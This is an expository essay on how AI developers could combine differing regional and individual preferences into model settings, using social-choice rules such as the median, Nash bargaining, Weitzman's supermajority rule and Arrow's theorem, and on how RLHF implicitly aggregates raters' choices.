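Gârbacea argues for personalization partly because averaging people's preferences hurts the same people repeatedly. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, since these users gain and nobody else loses. This claim is plausible for the length of an answer but not for help with dangerous research, where other people bear part of the risk.

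Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM study, proposed with colleagues in 2023 that people should be free to personalize a model within bounds. Countries or international bodies would set the outer limits, and the organization offering the model could add its own. Gârbacea's version of the idea sorts behaviour by its effects:

- Tone, length, format and level of expertise can follow the user's wishes.
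- Sensitive and value-laden subjects can vary with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people stay the same for everyone.

Advice about religion or an arranged marriage falls in the middle group, where regions disagree most and the proposal gives the least precise guidance. Even with personal versions, the three regions would have to agree on the outer bounds, such as the setting for virus research.

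Personal versions need far more intimate data than national ones. A system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences, and use that to persuade or exploit them. It may also satisfy a person's current values so well that they never reconsider them. A reasonable compromise is to start new users with a regional default and let their own stated wishes override it. Dao-Sy and colleagues likewise recommend using stated preferences where they exist, and say a system should never infer a person's values from their nationality.

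### Finding the harms of regional versions

A version built from a national profile can turn into a stereotype. GPT-5.4, for example, exaggerated how far Argentina and Canada exceed the world average in support for gender equality. Dao-Sy and colleagues address this by treating each persona as a survey average, not a real person, and using several of them. This helps only if the personas vary as much as people do. A tester can check by comparing the spread of simulated answers to each question with the spread in the survey. If real Nigerians disagree widely and the simulated ones don't, the version understates the range of Nigerian opinion. Repeating the swap of country profiles is also useful, because a "Nigerian" version that works equally well with Japan's profile contains little about Nigeria.

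A national version can leave a minority worse off even when it lowers the country's average loss. Suppose that 80 per cent of a country would choose a setting of 3, 20 per cent would choose 8, and the global default is 5. If loss is the squared distance from a person's preferred setting, a national version set to the average preference, 4, lowers the majority's loss from 4 to 1 but raises the minority's from 9 to 16. The average loss falls from 5 to 4, so the version would pass a test based only on the average.

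The panel method has a similar weakness. On the two models the researchers checked, at least one of the four personas ended up worse off, by the method's own measure, in 51 to 53 per cent of dilemmas. The researchers suggest a rule that protects the worst-off persona, but personas based on age would not reveal harm to a religious or ethnic minority. A tester should recruit people from these minorities, compare the old default with the new version for each group separately, and report the largest loss.

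Censorship is harder to deal with, because the government that demands it may also have the power to block the system. OpenAI's notices would at least let people know when to look elsewhere, but a government could forbid the notices too, and the company would then have to decide whether to leave. Testers can look for hidden censorship by asking every regional version the same factual questions, including ones each government would rather avoid, and listing the facts that only some versions give. They need to word each question several ways, because a model's answers vary by chance. Every omission should be disclosed in a notice and required by a law.

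Users can also switch versions by connecting through another country or, with some systems, just by claiming to come from there. This does little harm when the versions differ in tone or family advice, and it gives dissatisfied users a way out. It does matter when a region forbids something because it endangers others, so the common floor should cover those cases. Testers should try combinations of location, language, account country and stated nationality. If any combination unlocks forbidden help, the common floor has a gap. Testers should also check whether users can get stuck with a version they don't want, such as a Nigerian living in Tokyo who can't switch out of the Japanese one.

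The remaining worry is that people with different versions will have less information in common and find it harder to argue productively. Gârbacea takes this seriously but points out that a single model has the opposite effect. In research by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Giving every region the same facts with different emphasis would be a defensible compromise. A tester can check whether the versions give the same key facts and the main arguments on each side, but not what users remember. To measure that, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different versions for a few months and then quiz them on the facts and on what their opponents believe.

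### Extra controls in solar geoengineering

In solar geoengineering, the closest thing to a regional version is choosing where to inject the particles. Injecting them in one hemisphere cools that hemisphere more than the other.

The example of the warm and cool regions shows how much this could help. The warm region wanted 2.5 °C of cooling and the cool region wanted 1 °C, and with equal cooling the best compromise left a total damage of 1.125. If there are instead two injection sites, each of which cools the nearer region twice as much as the other, the best choice is to use only the site near the warm region. This cools the warm region by 2.4 °C and the cool region by 1.2 °C, and damage falls by 96 per cent, to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Some damage remains because the warm region wants two and a half times as much cooling as the cool one, and no mix of the two sites can give it more than twice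 as much.

Real countries would have more to argue about, because neighbours such as India and Pakistan would still get nearly the same cooling. The invented sites also don't account for rainfall. Injection in the north increases rainfall in the southern tropics, so a choice that gives one region the temperature it wants can disrupt another's water supply.

Extra controls can make matters worse if a few countries hold them. In *Identifying characteristics of effective geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni (2025) simulated about a thousand groups of up to five countries in an economic model of 155 countries and regions. Groups concentrated in the north or the south tended to inject in only one hemisphere, which caused large damage in the other. Requiring symmetric injection in both hemispheres greatly reduced this risk, because the group could then choose only the amount. Some small, geographically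 balanced groups came close to the ideal outcome without this rule. These results are all preliminary.

The rule against changing facts in local versions of ChatGPT probably involves a similar tradeoff. It prevents a few harmless adaptations, such as leaving out a detail that local readers find distasteful, but it also gives a government fewer ways to misuse its version.

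## Rules for turning regional preferences into one setting

A company can build regional versions for tone and family advice, but a common floor on dangerous research still needs one value for everyone. Suppose researchers have found, as in the three-region example, that region A wants 2, B wants 5 and C wants 9. More research won't show which region is right, because none is mistaken. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly argues that developers training AI models have to choose a principled way to combine people's opinions, since there is no single true preference to find. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training on people's ratings already combines them by some rule, even if nobody chose the rule on purpose.

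### Six rules on the same example

The population-weighted mean is 4.45, the setting found earlier to have the lowest total loss. The usual defence is the utilitarian view that a loss counts the same wherever the person lives, and that the best setting has the smallest sum of losses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by John Harsanyi (1955) in support of such sums. If a society's preferences between risky prospects follow the standard axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences, though the theorem doesn't specify the weights.

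The median is the setting wanted by the person in the middle when everyone is ordered by ideal setting. The first 45 per cent are in A and the next 35 per cent in B, so the middle person lives in B and wants 5. Majority rule with one vote each gives the same answer, because A and B together (80 per cent) prefer 5 to anything higher, and B and C together (55 per cent) prefer it to anything lower.

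The equal-region mean is (2 + 5 + 9) / 3 = 5.33. It suits people who see regions as equal parties to an agreement, as in the traditional view that states are equally sovereign whatever their size.

A fourth rule makes the worst-off region's loss as small as possible. Below 5.5 region C is worst off, and above 5.5 region A is, so the rule picks 5.5, where each loses 12.25. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar priority for the worst off, though he was writing about the basic institutions of one society. The rule doesn't depend on population, so it would still pick 5.5 if A had 79 per cent of the people and C had 1 per cent.

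Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, also considers what happens if the regions fail to agree. Suppose failure would cost every region 30 per head, perhaps because governments would block the system. A region's gain from an agreement is then 30 minus its loss, and the rule maximizes the product of the three gains:

[30 − (x − 2)²] × [30 − (x − 5)²] × [30 − (x − 9)²]

The product of the three regions' gains is largest at a setting of about 5.44. Raising the setting by 0.01 from there would increase C's gain by 0.41 per cent but reduce A's by 0.38 per cent and B's by 0.03 per cent, so the product would no longer grow. People who think a fair deal should share the benefits of cooperation may like this rule. It also favours regions that would lose little without a deal. If C stood to lose only 20 without one, the setting would rise to 5.91.

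The last rule requires three quarters of the people to approve any increase but only one quarter to approve a decrease. Region A can bring the setting down to 2 by itself, and B and C don't have enough votes to raise it again. The rule is based on the precautionary view that too much help with risky research is worse than too little.

| Rule | Setting | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Weighted total |
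|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 4.45 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 20.7 | 6.95 |
| Median | 5 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 7.25 |
| Equal-region mean | 5.33 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 7.73 |
| Nash bargaining | 5.44 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 7.94 |
| Smallest worst loss | 5.5 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 8.05 |
| Three quarters to raise | 2 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 49.0 | 12.95 |

(The losses come from unrounded settings.)

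The first five rules rest on very different ethical views, but their settings lie within about one point of each other and their totals differ by at most 16 per cent. People who disagree about ethics might still agree on a setting near 5. The three-quarters rule does badly partly because the table is based on the assumption that a setting that is too strict does as much harm as one that is too permissive. The rule's supporters reject that assumption.

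A company could also combine two of these views. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to minimize the total loss while guaranteeing that no person or group loses more than a set limit. If no region may lose more than 16, the setting has to be between 5 and 6, and 5 has the lowest total loss in that range. Raising C's weight from 0.20 to about 0.34 and leaving the others unchanged would give the same result. The strictest limit that any setting can meet is 12.25, which gives 5.5, the same setting as the smallest-worst-loss rule.

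Wojtowicz and colleagues tried such limits on the preferences of 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset. Without a limit, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. The limits prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

### When a three-quarters majority is optimal

Weitzman (2015) proposed the three-quarters rule for solar geoengineering in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. In his model, each person loses λ for every unit the setting is too high for them and 1 − λ for every unit it is too low. If λ is 3/4, overshooting is three times as bad as undershooting. He proves that the setting with the lowest total loss is also the one that wins when raising the setting requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires 1 − λ.

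The proof starts with the effect of raising any setting by a small amount ε. Let F be the share of people whose ideal is at or below the current setting.

1. People in this share move further from their ideal, and each loses λε.
2. Everyone else moves closer to theirs, and each gains (1 − λ)ε.
3. Total loss per head therefore changes by λεF − (1 − λ)ε(1 − F), which simplifies to ε(F − (1 − λ)).
4. This is negative, and the increase worthwhile, as long as F is less than 1 − λ. In other words, more than a share λ of the people must want a higher setting.
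5. As the setting rises, F can only grow. Once increases stop being worthwhile, they never become worthwhile again, so the best setting is the first one where F reaches 1 − λ.

Voting also leads to the best setting. When the current setting is below the best one, more than a share λ of people want to raise it, which is enough votes to do so. When it is above, at least 1 − λ want to lower it, which is also enough. At the best setting, neither side has more votes than it needs, so any proposed change can at most tie.

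In the three-region example with λ = 3/4, raising the setting from 2 to 3 would harm A's people by 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.34 and benefit the others by only 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.14, so the setting should stay at 2. B and C have 55 per cent of the votes, well short of the 75 per cent they would need to change it.

With λ = 1/2, overshooting and undershooting are equally bad, and the rule gives the median, 5. As λ rises, the answer stays at 5 until λ reaches 0.55, then jumps to 2. Two regions would therefore recommend settings three points apart if one thought overshooting was 1.2 times as bad as undershooting and the other thought it was 1.3 times as bad. Weitzman chose λ = 3/4 "somewhat arbitrarily" and suggested 4/5 for more cautious people and 2/3 for less cautious ones, but all three values give 2 here.

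It matters that lowering the setting is easier than raising it. In *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, Miller (2014) explains that an ordinary supermajority rule, which requires the same large share to move in either direction, leaves a range of settings that no alternative can beat. If the three regions needed 75 per cent for any change, that range would run from 2 to 5, and the company's original default would probably determine the result.

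### What Weitzman assumes

Weitzman calls it "a very strong assumption" that everyone has the same λ. Suppose people in A find overshooting three times as bad as undershooting, while people in B and C find undershooting three times as bad as overshooting. Raising the setting from 2 to 3 now increases A's loss by 0.34 and reduces the others' loss by 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.41. Total loss is lowest at 5, but the three-quarters rule still gives 2, because a vote records only which direction someone prefers. Such differences are likely for dangerous research, since some countries have more to fear from an epidemic and others from delayed medicines.

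The three-quarters rule also depends on losses growing in proportion to the distance from each voter's ideal. If they grow with the square of that distance instead, and overshooting still counts three times as much as undershooting, the best setting is about 3.29. The rule can't select that value because it always picks some voter's ideal. So even someone who shares Weitzman's caution could reasonably find 2 too low.

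The model also assumes that everyone in a country wants the same thing and that geoengineering costs nothing to produce, so countries needn't argue over who pays. It counts people equally in the total and takes the voting weights as given. Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why a country would agree to be bound by the vote. He presents the theorem as a starting point for discussion, and it seems more useful for its general lesson that risking the worse of two kinds of mistake should require a larger majority.

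The same lesson can favor a more permissive AI system. If refusing to help defenders find security flaws does more damage than helping too freely, a minority should be able to make the system more permissive, and making it less permissive should require a large majority. Weitzman likewise says his reasoning could be reversed in some scenarios. Ideally, he would have countries choose λ at a constitutional convention, before they know which side of the dispute they will be on.

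### Why regions would exaggerate

All of these results assume that regions report their ideals honestly. Under the population-weighted mean, region C can raise the result from 4.45 to 4.65 by reporting 10 instead of 9, which lowers its loss from 20.7 to 18.9. Region A has the same incentive to report 0.

If all three regions think this way, A reports 0, C reports 10 and B reports about 8.57. The result is 0.35 × 8.57 + 0.20 × 10 ≈ 5. B gets exactly the setting it wants by pretending to be far more permissive than it is, and A and C can't exaggerate any further because they are already at the ends of the scale. A company that took these reports at face value would think the regions are much more divided than they are.

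The equal-region mean and the smallest-worst-loss rule also end up at 5 when regions report strategically, partly because B's ideal happens to be in the middle of the scale. If B wanted 6, strategic reports under the population-weighted mean would give 5.5, while the median would be 6. Under Nash bargaining, regions can also lie about how much they would lose if no deal were reached. If C claimed it would lose only 20 and the others believed it, the setting would rise by almost half a point.

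With the median, no region has a reason to lie. C wants a setting above 5, but reporting 10 leaves the median at 5. C could change the result only by reporting a number below 5, which would lower it. A wants a setting below 5 but could only raise the result, and B already has its ideal.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that there are few alternatives to the median when voters with single-peaked preferences report only their ideal setting and the rule must be strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by lying. Every such rule that treats voters equally, and never picks a setting when another would suit everybody better, is the median of the voters' ballots and a smaller number of fixed ballots, often called phantom voters. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) restates Moulin's more general result for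 rules that do not treat voters equally.

The three-quarters rule is one of these medians, with 50 ballots added at 0 for every 100 real people. The middle ballot of the 150 belongs to the person a quarter of the way up the real population, who lives in region A and wants 2. A company can therefore make a rule more cautious by adding ballots at the strict end, without giving anyone a new reason to lie.

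The median encourages honest reports, but it doesn't account for how far people are from the result. The result would be 5 whether C wanted 5.1 or 10. If A had 51 per cent of the people, the result would be 2 regardless of what anyone else wanted. Side payments can also reward honest reports, but they create other problems.

The risk of misreporting depends on who reports the preferences. One person in a random sample of 1,000 has almost no influence on the average and so has little reason to misreport, but a government that reports for 45 per cent of the world has a strong reason to. It seems sensible to consider the mean when researchers estimate each region's ideal setting from surveys, and the median when governments state their ideals in negotiations.

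### Strategic raters of AI models

The same problem can arise when people rate a model's answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which each rater can misreport their preferences to influence the final model. In one method designed for people with different preferences, a single strategic rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care greatly about a feature that mattered to nobody.

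Completely removing the incentive to lie can also greatly reduce welfare. With *k* raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result that, roughly, a strategy-proof voting rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case with a median-based method that leaves raters a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as they provide more data. But the method requires that the model's features can vary independently of one another.

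Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined a proposal to average people's preferences about how self-driving cars should handle crash dilemmas. Each person's preferences form a list of numbers, such as how much weight they give to sparing the young, and the car follows the average of these lists. They assumed two groups and counted how often the minority got its way when the groups disagreed.

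Even when both groups report honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes. By the paper's formula, a minority of 30 per cent wins 26 per cent of disputes if the two groups' preferences are at right angles, and 13 per cent if they are 150 degrees apart. When the groups report strategically, the majority can cancel out whatever the minority claims. A stable outcome doesn't always exist, but in any stable outcome where neither group randomizes its report, the majority wins every dispute.

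Feffer and colleagues discuss drawing lots as an alternative, so that each group decides in proportion to its share of the population. This is also strategy-proof. In the three-region example, though, letting a randomly chosen person set the value would give an expected total loss of 13.9, exactly twice that of the mean. Drawing a new person for each request would be especially unwise for dangerous research, because a user could keep asking until the draw favoured region C.

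### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting can fail even when everyone is honest. Suppose the only options are 2, 5 and 9, and the regions rank them as follows:

- A prefers 2, then 5, then 9.
- B prefers 5, then 9, then 2, because it thinks late medicines are worse than extra risk.
- C prefers 9, then 2, then 5. It would like full access for its own laboratories, but it thinks a half-open system helps attackers more than defenders.

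Regions A and C (65 per cent) prefer setting 2 over 5, A and B (80 per cent) prefer 5 over 9, and B and C (55 per cent) prefer 9 over 2. Whichever setting the regions choose, a majority prefers another, and the order of the votes can decide the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a method for ranking options might be expected to meet:

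- It works for any consistent rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the final ranking.
- No one person's preferences prevail in every case.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. At least one must be dropped, and the first is often unnecessary. The theorem therefore doesn't show that collective choice is hopeless, as people sometimes conclude.

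Single-peaked preferences are the standard example. In the cycle above, C has two peaks, because it prefers both 9 and 2 to the value between them. If every region's preferences have one peak on the same scale, such a cycle can't occur. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking with the median voter's ideal at the top. An even number of voters can cause ties, but adding one fixed ballot breaks them.

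The population-weighted mean also avoids Arrow's impossibility result, but it does so by comparing the size of A's loss with the size of C's, which rankings leave out. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense because there is no common unit for what goes on in different people's minds. The median doesn't need them, which is an advantage when we can't tell from surveys whether 70 means the same thing in two cultures.

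### Two settings at once

Single-peaked preferences are much less help when regions choose several settings together. Suppose a second scale measures how freely the system helps people find security flaws, and that A wants 4 on it, B wants 8 and C wants 3. A region's loss is now the sum of its squared distances on the two scales. Consider three packages, with biology first and security second:

| Package | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C |
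|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| 3 and 6 | 5 | 8 | 45 |
| 6 and 7 | 25 | 2 | 25 |

Regions A and B prefer the second package to the first, B and C prefer the third to the second, and A and C prefer the first to the third. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each region has a single best value on each scale.

Miller describes a theorem by Charles Plott (1967) that no package can be unbeatable by majority vote unless the voters' ideals are arranged around it in balanced pairs, which hardly ever happens. Richard McKelvey then showed that without an unbeatable package, a chain of majority votes can lead from any package to any other, even one that everybody dislikes. An official who controlled the agenda and knew how everyone would vote could in theory get any result they wanted.

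Miller thinks the risk of chaos is exaggerated. Reaching an extreme result usually takes many votes that jump back and forth across the range of options, and realistic procedures tend to end up near the centre. One simple fix is to vote on each scale separately. The median is 5 for biology and 4 for security, which is the first package in the table, and no proposal to change only one of these numbers can win. But A and B would both be better off with 3 for biology and 6 for security. Trades across subjects can therefore help regions reach an agreement but also give some of them a reason to reopen it.

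Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a company can hold a separate vote on each kind of request without giving anyone a reason to lie, provided that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. The case for separate votes is weaker when settings are linked. A region that would accept more help with biology only if security is strict can't give a sensible answer about biology alone. And if two settings share a filter, so that loosening one also loosens the other, separate votes could produce a combination that the company can't build.

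### Whose preferences get how much weight

For the three regions, the weights can matter more than the rule. The table uses invented shares of users and wealth, which assume that C is rich and A has few users.

| Weights | A | B | C | Mean | Median | Three quarters to raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 35% | 20% | 4.45 | 5 | 2 |
| Regions | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.33 | 5 | 2 |
| Users | 20% | 40% | 40% | 6.00 | 5 | 5 |
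| Wealth | 15% | 30% | 55% | 6.75 | 9 | 5 |

Weighting regions by population has the simplest justification, because an epidemic can harm anyone, including people who have never used an AI system. Weitzman also gives countries votes in proportion to population. The main objection is that a few large countries could outvote all the others, and a government that keeps losing may block the system.

Weighting every region equally protects small countries, but it gives a person in a small region many times the influence of a person in a large one. The result also depends on where the borders lie. If C split into two regions that both wanted 9, the equal-region mean would rise from 5.33 to 6.25, even though nobody had changed their mind.

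Counting users makes sense for settings that affect only users, such as tone. It is a poor rule for settings on dangerous research, because it ignores bystanders. It can also protect the existing default, because people who dislike a system stop using it and are no longer counted. It would also exclude everyone in countries where the company offers no service.

Weighting by wealth is the hardest to defend because it can give regions less say after they have been harmed. The dollar weights in Rickels and colleagues' study did this to hot countries. Wealth can still be relevant to whether rich regions should pay for a safeguard that everyone needs, but it doesn't make a rich person's fear of an epidemic more important than a poor person's.

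There is also a case for giving extra weight to regions that are already badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking a little money from rich Peter to help poor Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so a rule based only on those preferences must treat the two cases alike, though hardly anyone thinks they are alike. Population weights for the three regions have the same problem, because they don't show which regions could cope with an epidemic.

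Disagreement within a region also matters. Suppose three equally large regions each cast all their votes as a bloc. In two of them, 51 per cent want 2 and 49 per cent want 8, and in the third everyone wants 8. The bloc votes produce 2, although 66 per cent of people overall want 8. Counting individuals avoids this, and a company that already has survey data could do so without asking governments. Whoever chooses the weights has considerable power over the result, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who that should be.

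For a common floor on dangerous research, population weights are probably the best starting point. The regions could also protect small countries, for example by requiring a majority of both people and regions for any change. In the example, B and C meet both conditions for moving the setting from 2 to 5, and no further change can then meet them.

### Preferences about other people

The rules so far count every preference, whatever the reason for it. But some governments may want a strict setting to keep their critics abroad from getting help with research or writing, and some people may want a system to treat a minority badly. Amartya Sen used "welfarism" for the view that only people's welfare or preferences matter when comparing outcomes, not motives or rights. A strict welfarist would count these wishes like any others.

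Sen also showed in 1970 that even meddling that looks harmless can cause problems. Suppose an AI system will discuss a controversial novel only with readers in a strict region, only with readers in an open region, or with nobody. The strict region's first choice is nobody. Its second choice is its own readers, because it considers them well prepared and doesn't want the open region to become even more permissive. The open region's first choice is the strict region's readers, because it thinks they need the discussion most. Its second choice is its own readers, and its last is nobody.

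If each region decides for its own readers, the strict region bars its readers from discussing the novel and the open region allows its readers to. Yet both regions would have preferred that only the strict region's readers discuss it. A rule can't always follow unanimous preferences and also let each region decide its own affairs.

The conflict disappears if the rule ignores what each region wants for the other's readers, and for questions like this one it probably should. But when A asks for strict limits on dangerous research in C, it is trying to protect its own people from a virus, and that wish deserves full weight. A useful test is whether the setting affects the people who want to restrict it in some way besides provoking their disapproval.

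Governments will learn to pass a test of motives by describing censorship as safety. Protections that don't depend on motives would be easier to enforce. For instance, the rules could exclude in advance any shared setting that stops people from criticizing a government or denies a minority ordinary help. The regions could then vote on the remaining settings. Because such protections restrict the majority and someone has to write them, they should cover only a few clear cases.

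## How training already combines conflicting preferences

Training one model on the choices of raters who disagree about which answers are better settles the disagreement, even if the company never chose a rule for doing so. The most common training method is close to an eighteenth-century voting rule. Its results depend on details that look purely technical, such as which answers the raters compare and where a contractor hires the raters.

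### From paired answers to a score

The usual way of training on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers and gives every answer a score. If answers *a* and *b* score r(a) and r(b), the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater picks *a*:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 1-point lead means a 73 per cent chance. The company adjusts the scores until the raters' actual choices are as likely as possible under the formula. The formula treats raters as interchangeable. If 73 per cent of choices favour *a*, the score is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards *a* or 73 per cent of people always choose it and the rest never do.

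The company then trains the language model on these scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to its earlier probability times e^(k·r), where *r* is the answer's score and *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the reward model has no information about who made each choice. They proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

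1. Raising an answer's score improves the fit if the formula predicts fewer wins than the answer really gets, and worsens it if the formula predicts more.
2. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, which is its Borda count.
3. Against the same set of rivals, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so scores and Borda counts put the answers in the same order.

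The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose raters from the three regions, in numbers proportional to population, compare answers at settings of 2, 5 and 9. Each rater picks the answer closer to their region's ideal. The second row adds an answer at 0, where the system refuses everything.

| Answers compared | Win rate of 2 | Win rate of 5 | Win rate of 9 |
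|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 9 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 20% |
| 0, 2, 5 and 9 | 75% | 63.3% | 31.7% |

Adding an answer of 0, which is nobody's favourite, changes the winner from 5 to 2, even though 55 per cent of raters still prefer 5 to 2. This happens because everyone prefers 2 to 0, but region A prefers 0 to 5. Whoever picks the answers for comparison can therefore change the shared setting without noticing.

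Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced the same effect in a real model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. They generated 2,048 choices from an invented population in which two people in five ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red, though most people preferred blue. When the researchers left green out, it answered blue. The experiment confirms the theory, but it covered only one question with three possible answers, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in commercial systems.

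Near-copies of an answer cause a similar problem. Raters usually compare answers from a language model, which may word one refusal fifteen ways, and each wording counts as a separate competing answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many similar versions, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

Borda count has the advantage of favouring answers most people can accept. If C supplied 60 per cent of the raters, B 30 and A 10, the answer at 5 would still come first among the original three, with a win rate of 65 per cent against 60 for C's favourite. Critics of the rule say it rewards bland answers.

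### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for university. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of raters and each loses 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grants, while each of the other raters gains 10. Mentioning the grants then raises average welfare by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units.

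But 80 per cent of choices go against the answer that mentions grants, so its score is 1.39 points lower. If the chatbot used to mention grants half the time, it will do so 20 per cent of the time when *k* is 1 and 1.5 per cent when *k* is 3, so a poor student may never hear about them.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025) calculated how large such losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the welfare they could have had. In their model, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more likely people are to choose the answer they value more.

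Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and 9.2 per cent of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everybody else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.04. The minority almost always picks its favourite, but the majority chooses against it only 55 per cent of the time because it hardly cares. The favourite therefore wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer, and no method can do better than guess which one it is. Yet it gives 0.092 units of welfare on average, about 2.5 times as much as any other answer.

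| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

These figures leave out the penalty for changing the model's behaviour. When that penalty is included, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. If nearly all comparisons involve an answer the model rarely writes, the reward model fits those comparisons well but can still misrank two answers the model writes very often. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when raters compare the model's typical answers. Ordinary losses may also be much smaller than the worst ones.

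More informative ratings would help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater, linked to the same person, are enough to work out which kinds of rater exist and how common each is. But comparisons can still miss some preferences. A rater who wants two equally large groups to receive a benefit equally often may not mind which group gets it in any single case, so her choices look like indifference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that comparisons of single answers can fail to reveal such a preference. They can miss a region's wish for balance across many answers for the same reason.

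### Unanimous preferences that lose

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests RLHF against two basic conditions for a fair ranking. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers *a* to *b*, then *a* scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the reward model can rank every pair as the majority does, training produces that ranking.

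Borda count meets the first condition. But a practical reward model can't set each answer's score separately, because it has to score answers nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues assumed that it scores an answer by adding up weighted features, such as length or politeness. They proved that RLHF and many similar methods can then violate both conditions. Every rater may prefer one of two very similar answers, while the rest of the data pushes the weights in the opposite direction. Fitting the rest of the data reduces the total error more than fitting this pair, so the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

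Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions. Roughly, it ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes, without contradicting any unanimous preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy shows that the failure can also occur with more flexible reward models. The proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. A reviewer can look for them in a dataset, since pairs of answers on which everyone agrees are easy to find.

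### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a separate reward model for each group of raters. The company needn't know the groups in advance, only how many to look for:

1. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on its members' choices, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
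3. Find the group that currently gets the lowest expected score from the language model.
4. Train the language model a little to raise that group's score, then return to step 3.

In one set of tests, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes. Random guessing would have predicted the minority's choices correctly 50 per cent of the time. A single reward model did so 70 per cent of the time when the groups were equally large, 49 per cent when the majority was twice as large, and 42 per cent when it was ten times as large.

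The researchers then compared the trained language models with the original one, using GPT-4 as the judge. With ten majority raters for each minority rater, ordinary RLHF beat the original model in 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. The new method beat it in 57.5 and 60 per cent. Results for two other pairs of groups were similar, so protecting the minority did not measurably harm the majority. However, the test used simulated people and only 50 requests, and the preferences of real regions may conflict more.

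It is also hard to say which group is worst off. Adding 5 points to all of a group's Bradley–Terry scores changes none of the predicted choices but makes the group look better off. A company needs some common reference point, such as each group's score for the old model, and which one it picks affects which group gets protection. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing several reward models makes training unstable and expensive.

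### Training towards a Nash equilibrium

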